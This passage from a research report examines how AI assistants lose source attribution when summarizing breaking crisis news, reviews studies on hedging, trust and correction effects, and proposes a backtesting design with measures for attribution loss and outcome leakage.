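Tests with retrieved text suggest that models don't make this adjustment unprompted. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models questions along with passages from Wikipedia, and asked how confident they were. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 40 percentage points. In a closer test of two of the models, they added false passages that contradicted a correct one. Confidence stayed about the same, although the models should have become less sure. Adding irrelevant passages made them more confident. Search results in the first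 hours of an attack contain plenty of false and irrelevant text. Larger assistants may cope better with conflicting reports than these small models did. But every question had a known answer, so the test can't establish whether an assistant knows how far to trust a governor.

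## What does lost attribution do to readers' beliefs and trust?

If an AI summary reports a death toll but drops "the health ministry said", readers have to judge the figure by how much they trust the AI system. No published experiment appears to have given people the same crisis summary with and without its sources and measured the effect on their beliefs. The closest experiments varied how confident an AI answer sounded, mostly on questions about trivia, medicine or academic subjects, and found that people generally rely more on answers without hedges. Older research on persuasion and memory suggests that people can keep believing a false claim after it is corrected, and surveys suggest that people partly blame news outlets for an AI assistant's mistakes.

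### Belief on first reading

Belem and colleagues, who measured how often models make claims sound more certain, also warn that more confident answers change people's beliefs more. They cite two papers for this, but neither fully supports it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, present a theory but no experiment. They define belief offloading as a process in which an AI answer helps to cause a belief, the person acts on it, and the belief lasts.

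The second paper does report an experiment, with a more complicated result. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 US adults judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions each. The participants set a slider between 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) and 100%, read an AI answer, and set the slider again. If *a* is 1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, then

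belief shift = *a* × (slider after − slider before).

Someone who moves from 30% to 70% on a claim the AI supports has shifted by 40 points and switched sides, while someone who moves from 70% to 90% has shifted by 20 points without switching.

The researchers wrote each answer in three styles: hedged, with phrases such as "I'm not sure"; emphatic, with words such as "undoubtedly"; and plain, with neither. Beliefs changed most when the answer was plain and detailed, although the researchers had predicted that more confident wording would change beliefs more. Emphatic answers also moved the slider, but fewer people switched sides. The plain style is the closest of the three to "At least 40 people were killed" with a link. The model also used it by default, leaving out words like "might" unless the researchers asked for them.

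Wu and colleagues' finding doesn't show that removing a source makes a claim more convincing. They counted phrases like "according to" as citations. A brief answer had one citation and one fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each, plus statistics. The most persuasive answers were therefore plain in tone but named more sources. In an older experiment, *Effect of Source Attribution on Perception of Online News Stories* (1998), S. Shyam Sundar similarly found that readers rated stories with quotations from sources as more credible than the same stories without them.

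Attribution can strengthen or weaken a claim, depending on what the reader thinks of the source. In the dam example, readers who knew the record of the governor's office could take it into account when judging the claim. Without the attribution, they can rely only on their trust in the assistant. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 94% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI, so many readers may believe an unattributed summary more than they would believe the governor.

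Hedges can also confuse people. In 19% of the trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, partly because they had misread which side it took. The figure fell to 12% when measured against the position participants thought the AI had taken. Participants were more likely to move away from the AI's position after hedged answers.

### How much hedges change reliance

A hedge can have a very large effect on whether people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question instead of checking it themselves.

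| Opening words of the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be an accident. Smaller differences deserve less weight, since there is no obvious reason for people to rely so much more on "fairly sure" than on "pretty sure". People answering trivia questions have little else to go on, whereas someone reading about a war may already have strong views about the army or the ministry.

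When an assistant doesn't hedge, people tend to think it is right more often than it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three models. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models varied in confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers in the models' default wording. Their estimates were also worse than the models' internal probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

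In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An assistant that turns one ministry's statement into three paragraphs about a missile strike could have the same effect. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate. That solution is harder to apply to crisis news, because a model's internal confidence is a poor guide to whether a ministry's claim is true.

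Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, compared two ways of expressing doubt. They randomly assigned 404 people to four groups and asked them yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. One of these saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", another saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…", and the third saw no hedges. The fourth group had no AI.

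First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to agree with them. People who saw these hedges also answered more questions correctly. Further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The results for impersonal hedges went in the same direction but were weaker and not statistically significant.

"The ministry said", unlike both kinds of hedge, expresses no doubt. Readers may not take it as a warning, especially if they are used to seeing it in every news story. If so, "the ministry said, and nobody has confirmed it" would affect their beliefs more than the attribution alone. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that small differences like this could matter, but the researchers didn't test either phrase.

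### What remains after a correction

People often keep using a false claim after they learn that it is false. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. For *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. The participants first read that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many participants who remembered the correction still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire.

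Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that corrections weaken the effect of misinformation but don't eliminate it. They disagree about whether the remaining effect is small or large. *Debunking* (2017), by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, combined 52 samples with a total of 6,878 people. Corrections reduced belief in the misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary, but a large effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations remained. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020), by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of −0.05, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The two papers pooled different sets of experiments, which probably explains part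 of the gap.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. Corrections worked less well when people had seen the false claim several times, when time had passed before the correction, or when the original source was credible.

Someone who doesn't know the source of a claim can't tell when that source has withdrawn it. Suppose an assistant tells the woman downstream that the dam has burst, without naming the governor's office as the source. An hour later she hears that the office has withdrawn its report. She may not realize that the report was the only basis for what she read, and may assume other people have seen the water. If she had known the source, she could have lowered her belief that the dam had burst from 60% back to her original 20%. AP's Michael Oreskes gave staff a similar reason for crediting other organizations.

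Naming a source that people trust can also make a false claim harder to correct. "According to Reuters, 40 people were killed" lends Reuters' reputation to a number that came from the ministry. If the number turns out to be wrong, readers may keep believing it longer than if the summary had named the ministry, particularly if they already distrusted the ministry.

A correction is more effective if it offers another explanation of what happened, according to earlier research reviewed in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). After the explosion in Przewodów, "Russia didn't fire the missile" would have left readers wondering who did. The later finding that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had gone astray answered that question. An assistant asked about the village today should give both parts of the correction.

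Most of these experiments made sure people saw the correction. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in the first hour of an attack may never see a correction, because the chatbot doesn't normally contact users when a source changes its account. The effect of uncorrected mistakes could therefore be larger in practice than either meta-analysis suggests.

### When people forget the source

Even if a summary keeps the source, readers may forget it before they forget the claim. This can lead to a *sleeper effect*, in which a message from a doubtful source becomes more persuasive over time. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss demonstrated the basic pattern in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave students the same articles but attributed them to either a trusted or a distrusted source. Some students read an article about atomic submarines attributed to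 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while others read it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

At first, the trusted sources changed more opinions than the distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. The students learned the facts in the articles equally well from both. In a follow-up experiment in 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of the source before measuring their opinions again, and this brought the difference back.

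Later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín's meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), found that people became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong impression at first. The increase was also larger when people learned about the doubtful source after reading the message.

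If the same holds for a single sentence, "The health ministry said at least 40 people were killed" would be safer than "At least 40 people were killed, the health ministry said," though AP's rule allows either order. But the experiments used whole persuasive messages, and a reader takes in a short sentence almost at once, so the order may make no difference.

The sleeper effect also limits what attribution can achieve. A reader who doubts a warring government's claim at first may repeat it as fact a month later. Kelman and Hovland's result suggests that naming the source again whenever the claim comes up could partly remedy this. An assistant that attributes the claim in its first answer but not in later ones would leave readers without that reminder.

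Nobody appears to have tested continued influence or the sleeper effect with AI summaries that keep or drop a source. Such a test would have to follow people for weeks, but most experiments on AI answers end within the hour. AI systems can also help correct beliefs. Rani and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%, and the reduction lasted. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

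### Do chatbots teach people to spot false news?

Missing attribution would do less harm to readers who can recognize doubtful claims on their own. This skill matters most for young people. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* cites Pew figures showing that one in five American teenagers regularly get news from language models.

In the Media Lab's own study, Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade people who had answered wrongly.

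| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy while using the chatbot, averaged over all sessions | +21.3 percentage points |
| Accuracy at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (could be due to chance) |
| Accuracy on new items just after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The second row measures lasting skill better than the last row does, and it shows no clear decline. The drop in the last row has led to the conclusion that chatbots make people worse at detecting false news, but people may have been tired after discussing four items, or may have grown used to relying on the chatbot during a session. The drop came almost entirely from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same.

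The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. The researchers divided 49 news items among the three sessions, and the fake items in the last session may have been harder to spot. Of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The study provides good evidence that a chatbot can help people judge the news item in front of them, but no evidence that it teaches them to judge news without it.

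The chatbot was also unusually reliable because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong, so participants had good reason to trust it. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer. Over the four weeks, the share of their messages that expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. Similar trust would be risky with an assistant that reports an unconfirmed death toll as fact.

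One participant complained in the first session that "The AI didn't cite its sources." By the last session, the same person said the chatbot had taught them to compare several credible sources. Comparing sources is a good habit, but readers can't tell from an unattributed summary whether the sources are independent.

### Whom readers blame

In a BBC survey published in October 2025, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, according to the EBU. The question was about information in general, and people might be more careful about a summary of a war. Still, the EBU's auditors found significant problems in answers about the news so often that complete trust in any current assistant is hard to justify.

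The BBC also asked adults how they would react if an AI news summary contained errors, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less. They held both the AI companies and the news brands responsible. Apple's false notification about Luigi Mangione shows how this could harm an outlet that had done nothing wrong.

These were answers to a hypothetical question, and people don't always do what they say they would. They may not notice the error, or may forget which outlet the assistant named. The survey also didn't vary the wording of the summary, which probably affects who gets the blame for a false death toll. If a summary names only Reuters, readers are likely to blame Reuters rather than the ministry, even though Reuters attributed the figure properly. Naming the ministry as the source and Reuters as the outlet lets readers see that Reuters accurately reported a false statement.

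An outlet that loses trust this way can't easily recover it, because it doesn't control the summary. Readers may also discount its next report, which could be an accurate warning. Readers place only part of the blame on the AI company, so the company has less reason to keep attributions than if they blamed the assistant alone.

Other surveys found a similar mixture of use and suspicion:

- Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults in April and May 2025, also found that people hold media brands directly responsible. Half thought AI would make online disinformation worse.
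- Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025) covered six countries, including Britain and the United States. People expected AI to make news cheaper and faster but less transparent and less trustworthy.
- In figures from the same survey reported by *What the public wants*, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people.

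The 12% is consistent with the third of UK adults who completely trust AI summaries, because someone can trust AI to condense an article without wanting it to write one. In Pew's August 2026 survey, most people who get news from chatbots said they saw inaccurate information there at least sometimes, but they could report only the errors they noticed, and a missing attribution is easy to overlook.

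### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies might worry that users will lose confidence in an assistant that keeps telling them a claim is unconfirmed. In the best-known test of this concern, *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues studied numbers in the news. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people read a single figure, such as one for unemployment. Others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure was uncertain.

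When a number was given as a range, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. This suggests that "between 12 and 40 people died" would reduce trust less than "the death toll is uncertain", provided a source gave that range.

Uncertainty can even increase trust when it comes from the people who made the claim. Jakob Jensen's *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (2008) compared news stories that did or didn't mention a study's limitations. Readers found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the story attributed the limitations to the scientists who did the research. A ministry that says its count is incomplete is in a similar position to those scientists, and an assistant that includes the warning with the toll might also gain trust.

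In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that technical uncertainty, such as ranges, had positive effects or none, while disagreement among experts often had negative effects. In the first hours of a war, the two sides usually disagree. People may trust an assistant less if it reports that Israel and Iran give opposite accounts, but they would be wrong to blame the assistant for the disagreement.

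Studies of AI answers are also fairly reassuring. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with help from a language model, and three of the four groups saw different displays of the model's uncertainty. The groups' average confidence in its answers ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale and did not differ significantly. Wu and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted an AI system more and did better at their task when it expressed an appropriate amount of uncertainty instead of too little or too much.

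Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered confidence in the AI, which is the main evidence on the other side, but the hedges also led to more correct answers. Losing some trust in an assistant helps people who trust it too much. A company that judges success by user satisfaction right after an answer could still see the hedge as a failure, since users won't know until later whether the confident version was wrong.

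Attribution may avoid part of this problem. "The health ministry says 40, and reporters haven't been able to reach the site" conveys as much uncertainty as "I'm not sure how many people died", but readers also learn where the number came from and why nobody has checked it.

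## How can the behaviour be tested on past breaking-news episodes?

Researchers can test attribution by giving an assistant only the reports that outlets had published by a given moment in a past crisis, asking for a summary, and comparing its wording with those reports. Because the crisis is over, they also know which claims turned out to be true. Nobody appears to have run such a test, but people who study AI forecasting use a similar method called *backtesting*, in which they ask a model to predict a past event using only information from before it. Their work shows how easily later information gets into such tests.

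### Choosing episodes

Episodes for the test can be chosen by setting a threshold that uses only first-hour information, such as alerts from at least two news agencies, listing every event that met it in a given period, and drawing 40 at random. This is fairer than using famous media mistakes, like most of the episodes described earlier, because the outcome can't influence the choice.

The choice of questions can also give away the answers, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer "no" from the fact that the answer is already settled, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A test that included only disproved claims, as NewsGuard's audits do, would have the same weakness. A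 crisis test therefore needs some claims that proved true, some that proved false and some that are still undecided.

### Rebuilding what was known

For each episode, the researchers assemble snapshots, for example at one hour, six hours and two days. The safest material is a copy that an archive made at the time. If a web crawler copied a page at 14:10, the page was public by 14:10, whatever date it displays now.

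Two forecasting tests use Common Crawl News, a continuous crawl of news sites. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) searches about 20 million copies of news pages, all saved before 1 July 2026. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources and releases new ones to the models a day at a time.

Daily snapshots are much too far apart for the start of a crisis. Hourly snapshots would need time-stamped news agency alerts or repeated copies of homepages, like those Nieman Lab used to reconstruct the Al-Ahli headlines. Some articles will be missing because the crawler reached them too late. These gaps matter less for attribution than for forecasting, because the researchers compare each summary only with the documents the model received.

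### Listing the claims

Two people then read each snapshot and list every checkable claim, its source and the outlets that carried it. They also decide whether a careful editor could have stated the claim as fact on that evidence. They should do this before learning how the claim turned out, because hindsight makes a rumour that proved true look better supported than it was. Other people later record how each claim turned out.

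In an invented example, a newspaper reports one morning that a bank has stopped withdrawals, citing two employees. The bank denies the report, but by the afternoon it has posted a notice confirming the stop.

| Claim | First source | Correct wording at 1 hour | At 6 hours | At 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has stopped withdrawals | Two unnamed employees | Attribute it and give the denial | State it as fact | State it as fact |
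| Three people were hurt in a crowd outside a branch | Police | Attribute it | Attribute it | Report that police now say one |
| A foreign fund has offered to buy the bank | An unnamed banker | Attribute it | Attribute it | Attribute it; still undecided |

The correct wording for the first claim changes during the day, as it did for Khamenei's death. If an assistant stated the claim as fact before it was confirmed, the test should count that as a fault, even though the claim proved true.

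The nearest existing test, *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses the same principle. It collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. Other models judged each claim "Real", "Fake" or "Ambiguous" using evidence cut off three days before the headline date, on the date itself, or three days after it. In one version of the test, the correct answer depends on what the available evidence supports. That answer is "Ambiguous" for 3,698 of the claims three days before the headline date and for 1,489 three days after it.

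LiveFact can't measure attribution loss because the models it tests return a verdict instead of a summary. Its evidence is also limited to page titles, outlet names and publication times, so it leaves out any attribution in the body of an article.

### Asking for the summary and labelling it

The request should resemble one an ordinary user would make, such as "Summarize what is known about the bank in about 150 words." It shouldn't mention sources, because that would test whether the model follows instructions. Also requesting a summary of perhaps 40 words would show how much the length limit affects whether sources are kept. Researchers should make each request several times, in a new conversation each time, because a model's wording varies.

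Two people who don't know the resolutions then label what happened to each listed claim.

| Label | What the summary says about withdrawals |
|---|---|
| Attributed | Two employees told a newspaper that the bank had stopped withdrawals. |
| Vaguely attributed | Reports say the bank has stopped withdrawals. |
| Hedged, no source | The bank may have stopped withdrawals. |
| Plainly asserted | The bank has stopped withdrawals. |
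| Omitted | Nothing |
| Wrong source | The central bank said the bank had stopped withdrawals. |

The labellers need a rule for sentences with more than one problem. For example, "The newspaper confirmed that the bank had stopped withdrawals" names only the outlet and also overstates the certainty, so the labellers should record the verb separately from the source. Researchers should publish how often the two labellers agreed, which the EBU didn't do for its audit.

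### The measures

A claim is *open* at a snapshot if the evidence doesn't yet justify stating it as fact, and *established* if it does. In the formulas, each letter is the number of open claims with a given label: *A* for attributed, *V* for vaguely attributed, *H* for hedged, *P* for plainly asserted and *W* for wrong source.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attribution loss rate | (*H* + *P*) / (*A* + *V* + *H* + *P* + *W*) |
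| False-doubt rate | Established claims presented as doubtful / established claims included |
| Wrong-source rate | *W* / (*A* + *W*) |
| Updating delay | Time of the first summary with the correction − time of the correction |
| Brier score | Average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome |

Suppose the one-hour snapshots contain 450 open claims. An assistant omits 150, attributes 180, vaguely attributes 30, hedges 15, plainly asserts 60 and credits 15 to the wrong source. Its attribution loss rate is 75 of the 300 claims it includes, or 25%. Counting vague attributions as losses would raise that to 35%. The wrong-source rate is 15 / 195, or about 8%.

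The loss rate excludes omitted claims because a summary can't mention everything. But an assistant could then lower its rate by including only the safest claims, so the researchers should also report the share of claims it omitted, which is a third in this example.

The false-doubt rate is the share of established claims that the summary denies, hedges or presents as one side's version. "The central bank's inspectors found that withdrawals had stopped" doesn't count, because it names a source without suggesting doubt. This measure keeps an assistant from scoring well by treating every claim as unconfirmed. Suppose there are 450 unconfirmed claims and 150 established ones. An assistant that treats all 600 as unconfirmed is right about 75% of them, but its loss rate is 0% and its false-doubt rate is 100%, an average of 50%. An assistant that states everything as fact has a loss rate of 100%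 and a false-doubt rate of 0%, which gives the same average.

At the earliest time point in LiveFact, a model that always answered "Ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2, which was right 81% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore also used macro-F1, which scores a model separately on each label and averages the results. By that measure, GPT-5.2 scored 64%, and always answering "Ambiguous" would score about 30%.

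Measuring the updating delay requires extra snapshots after a correction, perhaps at 15 minutes, one hour and six hours. Some summaries will never include the correction, so a median and the share that never update are more informative than an average. In a closed set of documents, the delay measures how soon the published evidence changes the summary. A live assistant may take longer because its search engine has to find the new article first.

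Goel and colleagues had models forecast 330 events over three months as the news arrived, and found large differences in how readily the models updated their forecasts. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made predictions only on the first day and didn't update them until the researchers added instructions encouraging updates. Some models also treated their own earlier notes as established truth, which led to overconfident mistakes. A crisis test should therefore include a second version in which the assistant's one-hour summary stays in the conversation when the user asks again.

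Wang and colleagues saw a related fault in forecasting agents, which sometimes favoured unofficial reports over newer official statements. An assistant that did the same might still report three people injured after police had revised the number to one.

The Brier score applies only if the model gives a likelihood. The researchers should ask for one after the summary is finished, since asking earlier could change its wording. They can score only claims that have since been confirmed or disproved. A useful comparison is a simple rule that assigns each claim a likelihood equal to the share of similar claims that proved true in the other episodes. For example, if 80% of police statements in those episodes proved true, the rule would assign 80% to each new police statement.

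### When the model remembers the outcome

*Leakage* is a more serious problem with older episodes. A model is trained on text up to its *training cutoff*, so its training data may include reports of how an earlier crisis ended.

Even a partial memory can distort a forecasting test, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They assume that memory moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome:

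forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome,

where *w* is 0 for no memory and 1 for complete memory. Suppose that a model would honestly put a claim that later proves true at 40%. With *w* = 0.5, it says 70%. Its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, so half the memory gives three quarters of the advantage.

To test the effect of leakage, researchers trained two copies of one model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. The more documents revealed an outcome, the larger that copy's advantage. With 64 documents for each outcome, the advantage averaged 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Many famous crises had outcomes that surprised people and that training text covered well, which are the conditions under which the researchers say leakage does the most damage.

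In an attribution test, a model's memory of the outcome could raise or lower its loss rate. If its training data included reports that the bank did stop withdrawals, the model may state this as fact at one hour, which raises the rate. If the data also included the police correction to the number of injured, the model may leave out the early figure, which lowers the rate. One warning sign is that the model asserts claims that later proved true far more often than similar claims that proved false. But good judgment about the evidence could produce the same pattern, so researchers would need to compare the model with people or models that have no access to the outcome.

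Telling the model to forget later events only partly solves the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when predicting later events. They compared accuracy on events that all the models could have seen in training with accuracy on events that none could have seen. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the category closest to wars.

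The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events. In one version of the experiment, more than 98% of it contained no such reference, yet the advantage remained. Reasoning models mentioned later events less often than the other models did, but their advantage was larger.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff isn't enough to detect memorization either. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, and four did significantly better on the older questions. The models couldn't have memorized those outcomes, but they had more background knowledge about the months closest to their training.

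### When later pages get in

A snapshot rebuilt with a search engine's date filter can include later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 forecasting questions. Google's filter returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. These judgments came from a language model, whose ratings matched people's exactly in 76% of the cases people checked, so the percentages are approximate.

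Leaks greatly improved a model's accuracy. On 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, the model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages containing major leaks. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

Later information got into the results in several ways:

- **Edited pages.** A database of missile launches first published in 2017 still passed a 2021 date filter, though its owners had added launches up to 2023.
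- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article about North Korea appeared next to a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had happened by 2024.

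Edited pages would be a particular problem in a crisis test because outlets update the same article all day. If the bank story now begins "The bank stopped withdrawals on Monday", a summary that states this as fact is faithful to the page. Researchers who mistook the page for a one-hour snapshot would wrongly count the summary as a lost attribution.

A search engine can rank even clean pages in an order that reflects later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute. The search engine was probably ranking old pages by what people came to care about later. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their archive by ranking pages with word statistics only from documents older than the forecast date.

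### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Leakage it can prevent | Leakage that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use events from after the model's release | Memory | Later pages in search results | Few episodes, and new models make the set obsolete |
| Change names and places | Some memory | Memory of a recognizable story | The model loses what it knew about the source |
| Give the model a closed set of documents | Later pages and edits | Memory | The test leaves out searching |
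| Screen live search results | Most later pages | Memory and pages the screen misses | Some valid pages disappear |

It is safer to test on episodes from after the model's release date than on those from after its official training cutoff, because the model may know about events past the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met China's president that year. It said there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Still, asking a model whether it remembers an event is not a reliable way to check whether the event was in its training data.

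If researchers test models only on events from after their release, they will have few episodes for the newest models, and many claims in those episodes will still be undecided. To compare several models on the same episodes, they have to wait for events that happen after the newest model's release. Wang and colleagues address this by generating questions automatically, so they can produce a new set for any date their news archive covers.

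Researchers can use older episodes if they change the names. Xu and colleagues replaced real names in the claims and evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and measured how often a model's answer changed. Frequent changes suggest that the model had relied on what it knew about the people involved. But a model can still recognize some events without the names, such as a missile killing two farmers in a neighbouring country. Changing the names also removes knowledge the model can legitimately use, such as which side of a war a ministry belongs to. A difference between its answers to the original and altered versions therefore doesn't show that the model remembered the outcome.

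Testing on a closed set of documents gives the most control. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that a small frozen set covers less than the live web and that agents use it differently. For attribution this is partly an advantage, because if the model has every article in full and still drops the source, the search engine can't be responsible.

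Testing the search step as well requires screening for later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection: a date filter, a model that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. Wang and colleagues had a model review every web page without seeing the question or the answer, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the model reviewed 3,087 pages at both low and high effort, its decisions matched 95.7% of the time. At low effort, it let through only 14 pages that it judged at high effort to contain later information.

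Their reviewer also withheld pages whose timing was unclear. Doing the same in a crisis test would probably remove many live blogs, which mix entries from several hours and contain much of the first reporting.

Researchers can also check the answers for leaks, meaning information from after the snapshot. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims and finding out when each became known. This is fairly easy with a summary. If it gives a death toll that nobody had announced by the time of the snapshot, the model either remembered the figure from later reports or invented it. The method can't detect cases where the model's memory only made the wording firmer.

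The most convincing design would use closed sets of documents about events that happened after every tested model's release. A smaller test with screened search could show how much the search step adds. Older episodes with altered names would also be useful, but their results would need more caution.

### Why automatic checkers can miss a lost source

Forty episodes with 15 claims each, three snapshots and several models would produce thousands of labels, so researchers will want software to help. Many automatic checkers use *natural language inference*, which classifies whether one text makes a second text true, makes it false or leaves the question open. "The bank said it had enough cash" leaves open whether the bank had enough cash. But a checker that only looks for support may mark "The bank had enough cash" as supported, because the article contains nearly the same words. It would then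 miss summaries that drop the source of a claim, which are the ones the test is meant to catch.

*SETI* (2023), a test of language models' inferences, lists 15 verbs that, like "reveal", imply that what follows is true, and 15 that don't. The first group includes "know" and "discover", and the second includes "claim", "hear" and "estimate". For *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (2018), researchers collected human judgments about a much larger set of English verbs. Ten people read each sentence, such as "Someone was told that a particular thing happened," and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe or maybe not" when asked whether the thing had happened.

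Earlier inference models made mistakes with such verbs. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) describes a 2019 study by Ross and Pavlick that compared models' judgments with people's. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) cites the same study as finding a bias that led to wrong judgments. After training on artificial examples, the models in the 2021 paper got at least 98% right on new examples of the same kind. This suggests software can learn the distinction in short, regular sentences, but the result may not carry over to news articles, which can name a source ten paragraphs before the claim.

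A list of verbs would also be too lenient for news. SETI puts "note", "observe" and "acknowledge" in the same group as "know". A checker that followed the list would treat "The ministry noted that 40 people had died" as proof of the deaths, though the ministry is still the only source. The test should attribute each claim to whoever made it, whichever verb the reporter chose.

### ConflictScore and other automatic judges

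Conflicting sources cause another problem. A common kind of checker accepts a claim if any document supports it, even if another document contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare every claim in an answer with each document separately. If *s* documents support a claim and *c* contradict it, the severity of the conflict is

*c* / (*s* + *c*).

If three articles say that withdrawals have stopped and one says they continue, the claim that they have stopped scores 1/4. One version of ConflictScore averages this score over all the claims in an answer, and another gives the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. Lower scores are better. In a test with 2,293 examples, the method correctly recognized whether there was a conflict 93% of the time.

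Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from contradictory passages. With a basic prompt, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports conflicted with at least one document. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute information and mention conflicts lowered this share only to 50%, and Qwen3-32B's share rose from 54% to 56%.

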